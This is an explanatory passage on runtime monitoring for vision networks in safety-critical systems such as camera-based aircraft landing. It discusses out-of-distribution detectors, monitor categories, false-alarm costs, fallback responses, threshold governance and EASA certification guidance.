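Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe a network that tells cats from dogs and receives a picture of an aeroplane. If the aeroplane has the features the network uses to make that distinction, the network can give a confident answer. They also trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it with dogs. The dogs' features overlapped so much with the cats' that a Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of only 0.537. The network mislabels every dog, so an error monitor that used the same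 features would have almost as much trouble detecting those errors.

This evidence counts equally against OOD detectors that use a network's features or outputs. What it does support is a check that examines the input independently of the network. In a later paper, Guérin and other researchers combine the approaches. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, divide monitors into three types by the question each one answers:

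| Monitor | Question | Example for an aircraft that finds the runway by camera |
|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | Is the system being used in the intended conditions? | Are the aircraft's position and angle within the planned approach? |
| OOD | Does the input resemble the training data? | Are brightness, saturation, detail and edges in their usual ranges? |
| Model scope | Is the network likely to be wrong? | Do the network's last-layer values match those of earlier correct detections? |

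The first two checks run before the network and the third runs after it. A blurred image can pass the position check because blur doesn't change where the aircraft is, so the other checks have to detect the blur. An aircraft far to one side of the runway can produce an ordinary image.

Dario and colleagues classify any monitor that uses a network's internal values or outputs as a model-scope monitor, whatever its designers call it. They do so because an abnormal value could come from an odd input or from the network handling a normal input poorly. Softmax scores, activation ranges and most of TERMon's features would fall under this type. A separate autoencoder that examines only the image would count as an OOD monitor.

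They judge all three types by the same measures: the dangerous errors a monitor removes (196 images in the brightness example), the dangerous errors that remain (63), and the correct answers it rejects (804). Unlike an AUROC, these measures show both the gain in safety and the loss of useful service.

### Choosing a response

How strongly a system should react to an alarm depends on how much harm a needless reaction causes. If one image in 1,000 is OOD, TERMon would raise about 76 false flags for each correct one. Responding to every flag then makes sense only if a correct response prevents more than about 76 times as much harm as a needless one causes.

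Discarding a single prediction usually does little harm. At 30 images a second, 1,100 false flags an hour would remove 37 seconds of video, mostly one frame at a time, and a tracking program can bridge such gaps with its previous estimate. But if the system discards every frame for ten seconds, it needs something else to act on.

A fallback system can fill that gap if it doesn't share the cause of the problem. A dirty lens would also affect a second network that uses the same camera, and a faulty accelerator might affect any other network that runs on it. Radar or satellite positioning would be more independent. The fallback may be less accurate than the main network, so switching to it after a false alarm can reduce safety.

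Slowing down gives the system more time and makes errors less harmful. A robot arm can often stop, but a car that brakes for no reason on a motorway creates a new danger, and an aircraft cannot stop in flight. A system should normally slow down or stop only on a combined alarm or when different monitors agree. TERMon can send its combined alarm directly to a separate safety controller, which doesn't have to wait for the processor that runs the network.

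A system can ask a person to check its flags only if they are rare. If each check took ten seconds, 1,100 flags would take about three hours of work for every hour of operation, while the two-of-three rule's 22 false alarms would take less than four minutes. The person also needs enough time to understand the situation, which a driver may not have.

False alarms matter least when the system only records flagged inputs for retraining, because nothing has to happen immediately. Experts would still have to look through 76 familiar images for each OOD image, but they would find some errors worth correcting among those. The recordings don't include OOD inputs the detector missed, so the device should also save a random sample of the inputs it accepted.

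Designers also have to decide when any response ends. During a lasting shift in which TERMon flags 13.6% of images, the two-of-three condition would hold only 5% of the time and would start about 50 times a minute. A car that drove cautiously only while the condition held would keep switching between normal and cautious driving. Keeping the alarm on until ten seconds have passed without a new one would almost always prevent this switching. With this delay, false alarms would keep the car in cautious mode about 6% of the time in normal operation.

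### Who may change the thresholds?

Changing a threshold affects the system's safety and availability, so the decision should not rest with whoever is bothered by the alarms. An operator could stop every false alarm by raising the threshold until the detector no longer responded to anything.

Designers usually choose the settings before deployment. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) is a software tool that automates this for 19 monitors. A user can set it, for example, to detect as many blurry images as possible while accepting at least 70% of familiar ones. The user has to decide which OOD inputs matter most, because no monitor is best for all of them. On a digit classifier, one method had the highest AUROC for random noise (0.89) but an AUROC of 0 for digits with inverted colours.

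Meyers designed the fault detector so that software can change its thresholds and weights while the detector is running. This helps when a sensor ages, but an intruder could also use this access to disable the monitor without changing its logic. TERMon's security analysis assumes that nobody can alter the monitor, and Sateesan and Dushku list protected thresholds as future work.

A sensible arrangement would let the safety team approve changes after testing them on recorded inputs, and let operators choose only among approved settings. The device should accept only signed updates and record each one. It should not adjust its thresholds automatically to match recent inputs, because after a week of fog it could stop raising alarms for fog.

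### What safety guidance requires

Aviation guidance treats monitoring as more than OOD detection. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines an AI component's operational design domain as the conditions in which its designers intend it to work, including limits on place, environment and time of day. According to Dario and colleagues, the idea began in vehicle safety, where it applies to automated cars. They add that EASA also stresses monitoring for OOD data.

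*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes three targets for runtime monitoring in EASA's guidance: the input, the output and the "situation representation", the network's internal picture of the scene. It argues that established methods cover the first two but not the third. Its proposed monitor checks whether the internal features the network needs for its answer are present, and discards the prediction if they are not.

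These are researchers' accounts of the guidance, so a manufacturer seeking approval has to work from EASA's own documents. Makers of cars and industrial machinery likewise have to work from the safety standards for their own products, which may set different requirements. A chip's OOD detector could provide evidence about inputs or internal activity, but it would not by itself show that the aircraft or car was within its intended operating conditions.

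That gap matters for certification, because simple rules are easier to justify than learned detectors. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) explains that engineers can measure an OOD detector's false-alarm rate on familiar data but cannot establish its absolute detection rate, because no data set represents everything unfamiliar. For a location check, they can estimate a minimum detection rate. If half of all unsuitable uses of a German traffic-sign reader happen outside Germany, and satellite positioning detects 99% of those, the check catches at least 49.5% of unsuitable uses.
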